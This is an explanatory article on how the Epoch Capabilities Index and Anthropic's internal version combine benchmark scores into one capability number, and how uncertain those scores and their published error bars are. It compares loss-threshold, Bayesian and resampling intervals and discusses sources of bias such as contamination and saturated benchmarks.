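# How uncertain are the capability-index scores in AI developers' system cards, and how do they compare with independent measurement?

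## What a capability index is and how it is calculated

A capability index combines an AI model's results on many different tests into one number. Each test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in a computer program, with a fixed way of marking the answers. Each model receives a score between 0% and 100%. When developers release a model, they report its benchmark scores, mostly in a system card, which describes how the company tested the model's capabilities and safety. The research institute Epoch AI publicly runs the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines several dozen benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the code is open to anyone.

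Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adapted Epoch's method for an internal version, the AECI (Anthropic ECI), which adds benchmarks that are not public. It has published the results in its system cards since April 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of one of those cards, says that Anthropic looks for an upward bend in the trend of these scores. Anthropic considers the result when deciding whether its models now speed up AI research enough to call for stronger safeguards.

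### Why one benchmark is not enough

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), a paper by three researchers at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also paid for the work, but the index belongs to Epoch alone. Its aim was to track AI progress over several years, which is longer than single benchmarks last. According to Epoch AI's short account of the paper, published under the same title, a very weak model and an extremely weak one both score 0% on a given benchmark, and a good model and a far better one both score 100%. The benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in between, and they improve too fast to stay there for long. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to the maximum, which Epoch AI says usually takes one to three years.

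Three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty show how a single test can miss progress. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME of problems in the style of an American competition for strong pupils, and FrontierMath of problems that would challenge professional mathematicians. In Epoch's table of results from 2025, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scores 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath at its medium thinking setting. GSM8K scores alone would have shown progress stopping in 2023, while FrontierMath scores would have shown none before about 2025.

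Averaging benchmark scores does not work, because nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results out of a possible 6,802 (179 models on 38 benchmarks), so about four in five were missing. The gaps are not random, because people test old models on old, easy benchmarks and new models on new, hard ones. If each model were ranked on just one score, the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 91% on GSM8K, would rank far above GPT-5, with 25% on FrontierMath. An index has to allow for the difficulty of the benchmarks each model was tested on, and nobody knows those difficulties in advance.

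### The formula

The ECI ties each result to three unknown quantities:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is a property of the model, and Epoch publishes it as the model's ECI. Difficulty is a property of the benchmark, measured on the same scale, and equals the ECI at which a model should score 50%. The slope, also a property of the benchmark, is how quickly the expected score rises with capability. The exponential function, exp, gives the relation an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is nearly flat around 0% when capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, then rises and flattens again near 100% when capability is far above it. Ho and colleagues chose this shape for its simplicity. They assumed that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability unless the test is too easy or too hard, and used a smooth curve to approximate that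 pattern.

The formula comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, so that examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. In the ECI, the test-takers are models. Standard item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark. For example, MMLU, a general-knowledge test with some 16,000 questions, enters as one percentage. Ho and colleagues used averages because question-by-question results are not available for many benchmarks. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would about double its weight without adding new information about any model.

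Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below the difficulty of ARC-AGI, and 5.4 times 0.21 is 1.13. The exponential of 1.13 is about 3.1, so the model's expected score is 1 divided by (1 + 3.1), or 24%. Epoch prints 25%, presumably because it calculated with the unrounded slope. The first three rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two follow from the same formula.

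| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Between 140 and 150 ECI points, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does, because the expected score rises by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML. But ARC-AGI is useful over a narrower range. A model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Between 165 and 170, WeirdML separates models better, because the expected score rises by about five percentage points on WeirdML and by only about one on ARC-AGI, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In the formula, saturation is this flat upper end of the curve, which a steep benchmark reaches sooner.

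### Filling in the unknowns

Capability, difficulty and slope cannot be observed directly. Epoch estimates all three together from the only data available, a table of scores with many missing entries.

A simple example shows why this is possible. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q. At that slope, a model that scores 27% is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so Q must be 10 points harder than P. Model B scores 50% on Q, which places it 10 points above A, and 27% on a third benchmark, R, so R must be 10 points harder than Q. Model C was tested only on R and scored 50%, which places it 20 points above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. The paper uses the term "stitching" for this process of linking benchmarks through models tested on both, and models through benchmarks they share.

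Real links are often weaker than those in the toy case. In Epoch's 2025 table, which covers only the three mathematics tests, no model has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so among these tests only the mock AIME can link them. Five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, but none scored above 7% on the mock AIME. Scores that low fall on the flat part of the curve and carry little information. Most of the connection between the school problems of 2023 and the research problems of 2025 therefore had to come from the other three dozen benchmarks in the index at that time.

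Real scores are also inconsistent with one another, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues used least squares to estimate 255 quantities (179 model capabilities, 38 benchmark difficulties and 38 benchmark slopes) from 1,324 scores. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, compares the scores that the formula predicts with the real ones, and adjusts all the quantities to make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power behind a model, so any steady rise in the resulting scores over the years is not built into the method.

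In November 2026 Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026, written with Emilia Álvarez) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as one reason. The formula for the expected score is unchanged, but the method of fitting it is different. Least squares looked for the one best set of values. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of what values are plausible before any data come in, which is very wide and flat for capability and difficulty. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, favouring those under which the observed scores are likely. This gives each AI model a spread of possible capabilities. Epoch publishes the mean of the spread as the point estimate, the single value people quote, and takes the error bar from the same spread. The Bayesian method also estimates how much scores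 scatter around the curve on each benchmark, so an erratic benchmark affects the result less than a consistent one.

### What goes in

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and puts the number of models with a published score at 264. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own reported results for the remaining 14, which are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. The developer-reported results are a risk because a company can choose which ones to publish. Epoch acknowledges this and relies on the other two groups to reduce the effect, because their scores are published whether or not they are favorable.

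Before the fit, Epoch adjusts the raw scores so that 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every benchmark. Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch counts 25% as 0 and 62.5% as 0.5. Epoch also adjusts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw 57% would count as 1. Many models have several settings, such as how long they think before answering, and Epoch takes each model's highest score on each benchmark. A published ECI can therefore combine a mathematics score from one setting with a programming score from another.

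A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after these adjustments to get an index score. If it has them, all its other scores count too, including those near 0 or 1. Epoch previously required any four scores, and some of its pages still state the old rule. The change matters most for the strongest models, which might have a dozen scores of 95% or higher and still not qualify, because very good and outstanding models score about the same on a saturated benchmark.

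### What the numbers on the scale mean

The scores alone do not settle the scale. Add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, and the formula predicts exactly the same results, because only the difference between the two enters it. Double all capabilities and difficulties and halve all slopes, and again nothing changes. Somebody has to choose a zero and a unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In their paper Ho and colleagues gave the old common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index Epoch stretches the scale so that two anchor models land on round numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 130 and GPT-5 on 150:

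ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (capability of GPT-5 − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Applied to the paper's figure for GPT-4, this formula gives 125.0, close to the 125.7 in Epoch's 2025 table, which uses slightly different data. At the upper end, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

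A score of 166 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. It is not a percentage, and the scale has no upper limit and does not include humans. Astra leads GPT-5 by 16 points, which is four fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Readers who remember using those two models can get at least a rough idea of how large Astra's lead is.

The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed at 130 and 150, so new results can't change the 20-point gap between them. If new data made GPT-5 look only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their scores would stay the same and every other gap on the scale would widen.

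Even without that, scores move. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new model or a new set of results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the score of every model that took the benchmark. A model can therefore gain or lose points although nobody has tested it again. Epoch describes such shifts as slight. Its 2025 table, whose newest model dates from that September, and Epoch AI's table of September 2026 allow a check on models that were already old by then:

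| Model | ECI, 2025 table | ECI, September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.1 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 |

Neither table lists every score behind each value, so some of these models may have gained or lost a result between the two. But a new result is unlikely for Vicuna, a chat model from spring 2023 that hardly anyone still tests, and six points is more than "slight" suggests. Both tables also predate the Bayesian model. Two ECI values are safe to compare only if they come from the same fit, so a value copied from a table last year cannot safely be compared with a current one.

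Equal distances on the scale may not mean equal progress. Epoch calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do with IQ points. That seems right, because the logistic curve sets how many points a given rise in benchmark scores is worth. A different curve would space the models differently but would probably keep their broad order.

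The spacing of scores on the index has some outside support. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely track the logarithm of this horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their equation, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points; Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was 5. Equal steps on the index therefore corresponded roughly to equal multiples of the time horizon. Epoch has since added METR's results to the benchmarks in the ECI, so the agreement is now a less independent check.

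### One number for many abilities

The formula treats each model as having a single capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models. They kept the assumption to test how well it could predict benchmark scores, and it did fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues treat this pattern as weak evidence that companies train for different strengths.

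Near the top of the scale, such differences can be larger than the gaps between models. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra nevertheless leads the general index by two points. A separate index is more useful to a reader who cares about one kind of work, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field may look mediocre on the general index.

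The company Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results on a fixed set of tests using weights the company sets in advance. Every model must be run on the whole set, and its score depends only on its own results, so the score doesn't change when other models are added. Once the tests become too easy, however, the company has to replace some of them, and scores from before and after the change are no longer on the same scale. The ECI can add new tests while keeping the same scale, but its scores depend on a statistical model and on the results of other AI models.

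## How the error bars are calculated

Epoch and Anthropic publish index scores with error bars, which show how far off the point estimate might be. They are easy to calculate for a single benchmark. A model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%, and a textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which is the typical size of the error that chance alone produces. An index score has no such simple formula, because a single fit estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so an error in any of them affects the others.

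This section compares three methods of calculating error bars: the one in the paper behind the index, the one Epoch adopted in November 2026, and a resampling method, which the calculations below assume Anthropic used for its system cards. In a simple example with the same data, the longest error bar would be about seven times as long as the shortest, though charts draw all three the same way.

### The paper's method: shifting a score until the fit gets worse

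The least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used gives no range. To get one, they moved one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the loss, which is essentially the total squared error that the fit minimises, was 5% higher. The error bar ends at that point. They calculated error bars for benchmark difficulties in the same way, and these were much longer for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well.

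The 5% threshold has no probability attached to it, but least-squares theory gives a rough conversion. Moving a value by k standard errors raises the loss by a fraction of about k² / (N − p), where N is the number of scores and p the number of estimated quantities. The paper had 1,324 scores and 255 quantities, so a 5% rise corresponds to

k = √(0.05 × 1,069) = 7.3 standard errors

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the paper's bars would be almost four times as long. The paper doesn't give this conversion, which is an inference that ignores the mild penalty in the fit and assumes that scores scatter independently and by similar amounts. The curve's bends also matter over so long a shift.

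A more basic problem is that the threshold is a percentage of the loss for the whole table. If Epoch doubled the table by adding other models and benchmarks with equally noisy results, the error bar for GPT-4 would grow by about 40%, even though the evidence about GPT-4 would be no weaker. The bars can therefore show which values in one fit are more certain than others, but not how likely a value is to be right.

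### Epoch's current method: a credible interval

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report on the Bayesian method to 4 November 2026. Barry's reasons for the change include better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models.

The method needs an explicit assumption about how far real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own noise level:

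standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

The noise level is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. If the noise level is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%.

A benchmark's slope determines how many index points this scatter corresponds to. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point changes the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Assuming a noise level of 0.10 (10 percentage points) on both, estimating a model's capability from a single result gives a standard error of about 2 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 5 for WeirdML. Results from more benchmarks reduce the standard error, and benchmarks with less noise and steeper slopes reduce it most.

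The priors allow capability and difficulty to take any value from −50 to 50 on a raw scale where the typical slope is 1. Epoch converts these values to ECI points only after the fit. If the typical slope on the ECI scale is between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, one raw unit equals about 5 to 12 ECI points, so the allowed range is at least 475 points wide. Real scores differ by less than a fifth of that, so these priors should have little influence on them.

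Epoch assumes that benchmarks have somewhat similar slopes and noise levels, and estimates how similar from the data. The fit pulls a benchmark with few scores towards the values typical of the others, while a benchmark with many scores can differ from them.

The computer then normally produces 4,000 draws, each a complete set of values, in four runs of 1,000. Epoch checks that the four runs agree and repeats the fit with more draws if they don't. A model's interval goes from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its capability values across the draws.

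This is a 90% credible interval, so if the statistical model and the priors are right, there is a 90% probability that the true capability lies inside it. The benchmark difficulties and slopes also vary from draw to draw, so every AI model's interval includes uncertainty about the benchmarks.

Old error bars can't be converted into new ones by multiplying by a fixed factor, because the old ones depended on the size of the whole table, while the new ones depend mainly on how many informative results a model has and how noisy the benchmarks behind those results are.

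Epoch's new method uses a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch enters a perfect score as 0.999 and a zero as 0.001. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

Epoch's formula is sensitive to the number entered for a perfect score. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.10, and compare expected scores of 98% and 90% as explanations. Entering the perfect score as 0.99 would favour 98% by about 12 to 1. Entering it as 0.999 would favour 98% by about 1,000 to 1, and entering it as 0.9999 by about 85,000 to 1, even though the model's answers are the same. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so the choice matters most for them, but their intervals do not include any uncertainty about it.

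### Why the anchor models have no error bar

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval on the ECI because Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150. Epoch does not know their capabilities exactly, and their raw values vary from draw to draw like those of any other model. But it shifts and stretches each draw separately so that these two models always get the same scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150, so the uncertainty in their raw capabilities adds to the other models' intervals. Suppose that in one draw the raw capabilities are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.0 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for a newer model. The newer model's ECI is then 130 + 20 × 3.5 / 2.0, or 165. If GPT-5's raw capability is 2.8 in a second draw and the other two are unchanged, the newer model's ECI rises to 130 + 20 × 3.5 / 1.8, or 169, even though its own raw capability is the same.

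The effect grows with distance from the anchors. For small errors, and with all errors measured in ECI points, the error in a model's published score is approximately

own error + (t − 1) × error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet − t × error of GPT-5

where t is the model's distance from 130 divided by 20. For a model at 140, t is 0.5, so half of any error in GPT-5's position carries over. For a model at 166, t is 1.8, and an error of one point in GPT-5's position moves the newer model by 1.8 points in the opposite direction. Some of this cancels when both models took the same benchmarks, because their own errors then tend to go the same way.

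An interval on the ECI therefore describes a model's position relative to the two anchors. The probability that a model is better than GPT-5 is the share of draws in which it scores above 150. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions that Epoch may revisit the anchors. If Epoch replaced GPT-5 with another model, GPT-5 would gain an interval and the new anchor would lose one, without any new evidence about either.

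### Resampling: refitting on part of the benchmarks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the model's index score. We assume Anthropic calculates the range around that score as follows. It leaves out a random fifth of the benchmarks, refits the index on the rest and records the score. It does this 100 times, with a new random selection each time, and reports the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the scores.

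About 95 of the 100 refits fall inside that range by construction. But the chance that it contains the model's true capability can be much lower, because the refits are so similar. Any two share at least three quarters of their benchmarks.

The simplest case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model's index score were the plain average of n readings, one from each benchmark, and the readings had a variance of s². Suppose also that the benchmarks were a random sample from a much larger pool that the developer could have used. The variance of the average, which measures how much it would change with a fresh sample of benchmarks, is then

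s² / n

A refit averages only m of the n readings, drawn without replacement. The variance of that smaller average around the full one is

(s² / m) × (1 − m/n)

The second factor is the share of the readings that the refit leaves out. When m is 80% of n, the formula gives

(s² / 0.8n) × 0.2 = 0.25 × s² / n

The variance of the refits is a quarter of the variance of the estimated score, so their standard deviation is half the ordinary standard error. The middle 95% of the refits therefore extends 0.98 standard errors (1.96 × 0.5) to each side. If errors are normally distributed, a range of that width contains the true value about 67% of the time.

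The delete-d jackknife, a standard method that estimates errors by refitting with d of the n observations left out at a time, multiplies the variance of the refits by (n − d) / d. When d is a fifth of n, the multiplier is 4, which doubles the width of the interval.

This derivation applies textbook statistics to the assumed procedure and is not a finding from the card. It describes Anthropic's range only if Anthropic resamples this way and publishes the percentiles without such a correction. Because the index is fitted rather than averaged, leaving out a benchmark can also weaken the links between other models and benchmarks, which may make the refits vary more than they would for a simple average. If two or three hard tests supply most of the information about a strong model, the result also depends heavily on which refits lacked them. Doubling the width is therefore a reasonable first guess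 at the correction.

Such an interval is useful as a sensitivity test. It shows how much the score would move if a random fifth of the benchmarks were missing, and it needs no correction for that purpose. A developer could fairly reply that it was never meant to contain the true capability with 95% probability. But a statement such as "the model is above the earlier trend with 95% confidence" requires the wider range.

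Using only 100 refits also adds some error. Only two or three of the 100 scores lie beyond each end of the interval, so a few unusual selections of benchmarks determine where it ends. For normally distributed scores, each end has a standard error of about 14% of its distance from the centre. Running 10,000 refits would reduce that to 1.4%, but the interval would still be half as wide as it should be.

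### The same data under all three methods

A hypothetical model has results on 40 benchmarks. Each result alone gives an estimate of the model's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The index score is the average of these estimates, so its standard error is 10 / √40, or about 1.6 points.

| Method | Range shown | Standard errors to each side | Points to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss rises by 5% | 7.3 | 11.5 |
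| Epoch's Bayesian model | 90% credible interval | 1.64 | 2.6 |
| Refits on 80% of the benchmarks | Middle 95% of refits | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary 95% interval, for comparison | 95% | 1.96 | 3.1 |

The first row assumes a table of the same size as the paper's, and the Bayesian row assumes that the readings are independent and that the difficulties and slopes are well known. If Epoch's interval and the range from the refits differed only in their stated levels, the range from the refits would be 1.19 times as wide as Epoch's (1.96 / 1.645). In the example, it is only about 60% as wide. A shorter bar in a system card than on Epoch's website doesn't by itself show that the developer measured more precisely.

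In this example, the "95%" range from the refits is about as wide as an error bar of one standard error on each side. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that such bars mislead because readers assume they almost certainly contain the true value, when they do so only about 68% of the time. He also complains that AI developers often leave their error bars unlabelled or describe the procedure without stating the confidence level. To interpret a resampling interval, the reader needs to know the confidence level, what share of the data each refit used, and whether the developer corrected for that share.

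### Comparing two models

Many readers call two scores a tie if their error bars overlap. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, uses the same rule. It counts one model as better than another only if the first model's 95% interval is entirely above the second's.

That rule is stricter than a 5% significance test. When two 95% intervals just touch, as Arawjo points out, the p-value is about 0.006, so chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1% of cases. This is because two independent errors rarely reach their extremes in opposite directions at the same time. If two scores are equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of one score, rather than twice. For example, if one model scores 20% and another 25%, each plus or minus 3 points, the intervals overlap, yet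 the p-value is about 0.02.

On a capability index, overlap is an even worse guide because the errors are correlated. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of FrontierMath, every model with a good FrontierMath score gets too high an ECI. Both models in a comparison may be several points too high, and the difference between them still about right. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

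√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with ECI scores of 166 and 164, are two points apart. Suppose for illustration that each had a 90% interval of plus or minus 4 points. Their intervals would overlap almost entirely, but the probability that Astra is ahead would depend on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation between the errors | Probability that Astra is ahead |
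|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

Epoch's 4,000 draws make it unnecessary to estimate the correlation, because each draw contains a capability for both models under the same benchmark difficulties and slopes. If Astra is ahead in 3,600 of the draws, the probability that it is the more capable model is 90%, given the statistical model. Anchoring doesn't affect this count, because shifting and stretching a draw doesn't change which model is ahead.

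A reader who has only the two published intervals can treat their errors as independent. But errors for models tested on the same benchmarks should usually be positively correlated, and in that case assuming independence understates how likely the higher-scoring model is to be ahead.

A developer that resamples could also count how often one of its models leads another across the refits, but that share would not be the probability that the model is actually ahead. If the gap between the models equals one standard error of the difference, the better-scoring model has an 84% probability of being ahead. In the simple case above, where the spread of the refits is half what it should be, that model would lead in about 98% of them.

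### Errors that the intervals leave out

All three methods measure how much a result could vary if the scores and the statistical model are basically sound. An error that shifts many scores in the same direction can leave the interval unchanged.

One such error is contamination, where test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. If contamination raises all of a model's scores from 50% to 60% on benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, the model's index score rises by 4 points. The interval stays about as narrow as before, because the inflated scores are consistent with one another. Deliberate training towards particular benchmarks has the same effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the best proprietary models than the index shows.

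Wrong answer keys cause a different error. A perfect model scores 95% on a benchmark in which 5% of the official answers are wrong. With a slope of 0.1, the formula places that model 29 points above the benchmark's difficulty, even if its true ability is much higher. Epoch can correct only for known errors in the answer key.

Finding such faults requires checking the benchmark itself. Scale AI removed faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam after a public bug bounty. It also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, and it keeps a private set of questions to measure whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

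Score selection can also introduce bias. Developers may publish only their better results, and Epoch takes the highest score when a model has several settings. If three settings are equally good and each result has a random error of 2 percentage points, the highest of the three will be 1.7 points too high on average. The Bayesian model treats that score as an ordinary result.

Finally, Epoch's calculation treats an AI model's deviation from the curve on one benchmark as independent of its deviations on others, which may be wrong. A model that does better than expected on one programming test will probably do so on others. If 40 benchmarks consisted of eight families of five, and deviations within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of a simple average would be about 1.7 times the calculated one (√(1 + 4 × 0.5)). Refitting with a random fifth of the benchmarks left out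 would also miss most of this extra uncertainty, because it seldom removes a whole family. Leaving out entire families, such as all the programming tests, would show more of it.

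## Why a new model's score is the least certain

In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from 1 September 2026, the error bars of OpenAI's main models grow with each release:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
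| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 5.7 |

Epoch calculated these intervals before it adopted the Bayesian method, using a bootstrap, which refits the index many times on randomly resampled data. The intervals grow partly because the later models are further from GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150 to anchor the scale. Most of the remaining growth is probably because a new flagship model scores close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks.

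Of the seven models that have taken first place since GPT-5, the latest in the table, Claude Fable 5, has the widest interval, at 6.4 points. The widest intervals in the whole table belong to weak old models. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small chat model from April 2023, has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. Its interval is so wide because a model that fails nearly everything is as hard to score precisely as one that passes nearly everything.

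### The error from a single benchmark

Dividing how much scores scatter by how steeply the curve rises gives the error of a single benchmark result in index points. With p for the expected score and σ for the benchmark's noise level, the scatter in Epoch's model is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), and the logistic curve rises by slope × p(1 − p) for each ECI point:

error in capability ≈ 2σ / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

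This treats the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known exactly, and the curve as straight over the length of the error. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.05, it gives:

| Expected score | Scatter (percentage points) | Rise per ECI point (percentage points) | Error (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
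| 95% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

Benchmark scores scatter less near the top, but the curve relating capability to expected score flattens much faster than the scatter shrinks. As the expected score goes from 50% to 99%, the scatter falls to a fifth and the rise in expected score per index point falls to a twenty-fifth, so the error in the capability estimate becomes five times as large.

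A noise level of 0.05 is somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI centres its prior for the typical benchmark on 0.1, which would double every error in the last column. Epoch also assumes that scores scatter less near the top of the scale, but errors from wrong answer keys or refused questions may not shrink there. If scores on this benchmark scattered by 5 percentage points at every level, a score of 99% would have an error of about 24 ECI points.

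A benchmark with a shallower slope is less precise for models expected to score 50%, where precision is highest, but it loses precision more slowly as a model's capability moves away from the benchmark's difficulty. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and the same noise level, the error at an expected score of 50% is 2.5 points. For a model 20 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks, the error is 3.3 points on WeirdML and 3.9 on ARC-AGI.

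### Why easy benchmarks add little

Statisticians measure the contribution of a single result by its information, which is 1 divided by the squared error. If the errors are independent, the information from different benchmarks adds up. For one benchmark it is

information = slope² × p(1 − p) / (4σ²)

On the benchmark in the table, a result provides 1.10 units of information at an expected score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. One result at 50% therefore provides about as much information as five at 95% or 25 at 99%.

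Suppose an index consists of nine such benchmarks, with difficulties of 120, 125 and so on up to 160. Every model takes all nine:

| Model's true ECI | Error (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| 140 | 0.5 |
| 160 | 0.6 |
| 170 | 1.2 |
| 180 | 3.2 |

The model at 180 has as many results as the model at 140, but its error is more than six times as large. For the model at 170, adding nine benchmarks matching the original nine in difficulty would reduce the error from 1.2 to 0.8. Adding a single benchmark of difficulty 170 would reduce it to 0.7, because that one result carries more information than the original nine together.

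A result of 0.9, the highest that counts towards Epoch's minimum of four results, still provides 36% as much information as a result of 0.5. Four results of 0.9 give an error of 0.8 points on benchmarks like the one above, but 4.2 points on benchmarks with a slope of 0.08 and a noise level of 0.10. A model can therefore meet Epoch's minimum and have a very uncertain score.

### The shortage of hard benchmarks

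Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview charts benchmark difficulty and model capability on the same scale, and most of the benchmarks fall below the model. Anthropic gives this as the reason the model's score is more uncertain, and it calls the supply of benchmarks at the frontier a bottleneck. Its index used hundreds of benchmarks, but too few were hard enough for this model.

Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of AI research skills. The card no longer reports results on tasks scored from 0 to 1, because recent generations of models score too similarly on them. It still reports results on open-ended tasks, such as making a training program run as fast as possible, where a better model can always score higher.

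Even benchmarks designed to be extremely hard don't stay hard for long. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June of that year, scored 88%. Epoch corrected many of the problems between the two tests, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. At 88%, the benchmark still measures capability fairly well, with an error about 1.5 times the smallest it can achieve. But if the benchmark's slope is about 0.21, a model five ECI points stronger than Fable 5 would score about 95%, where the error is larger.

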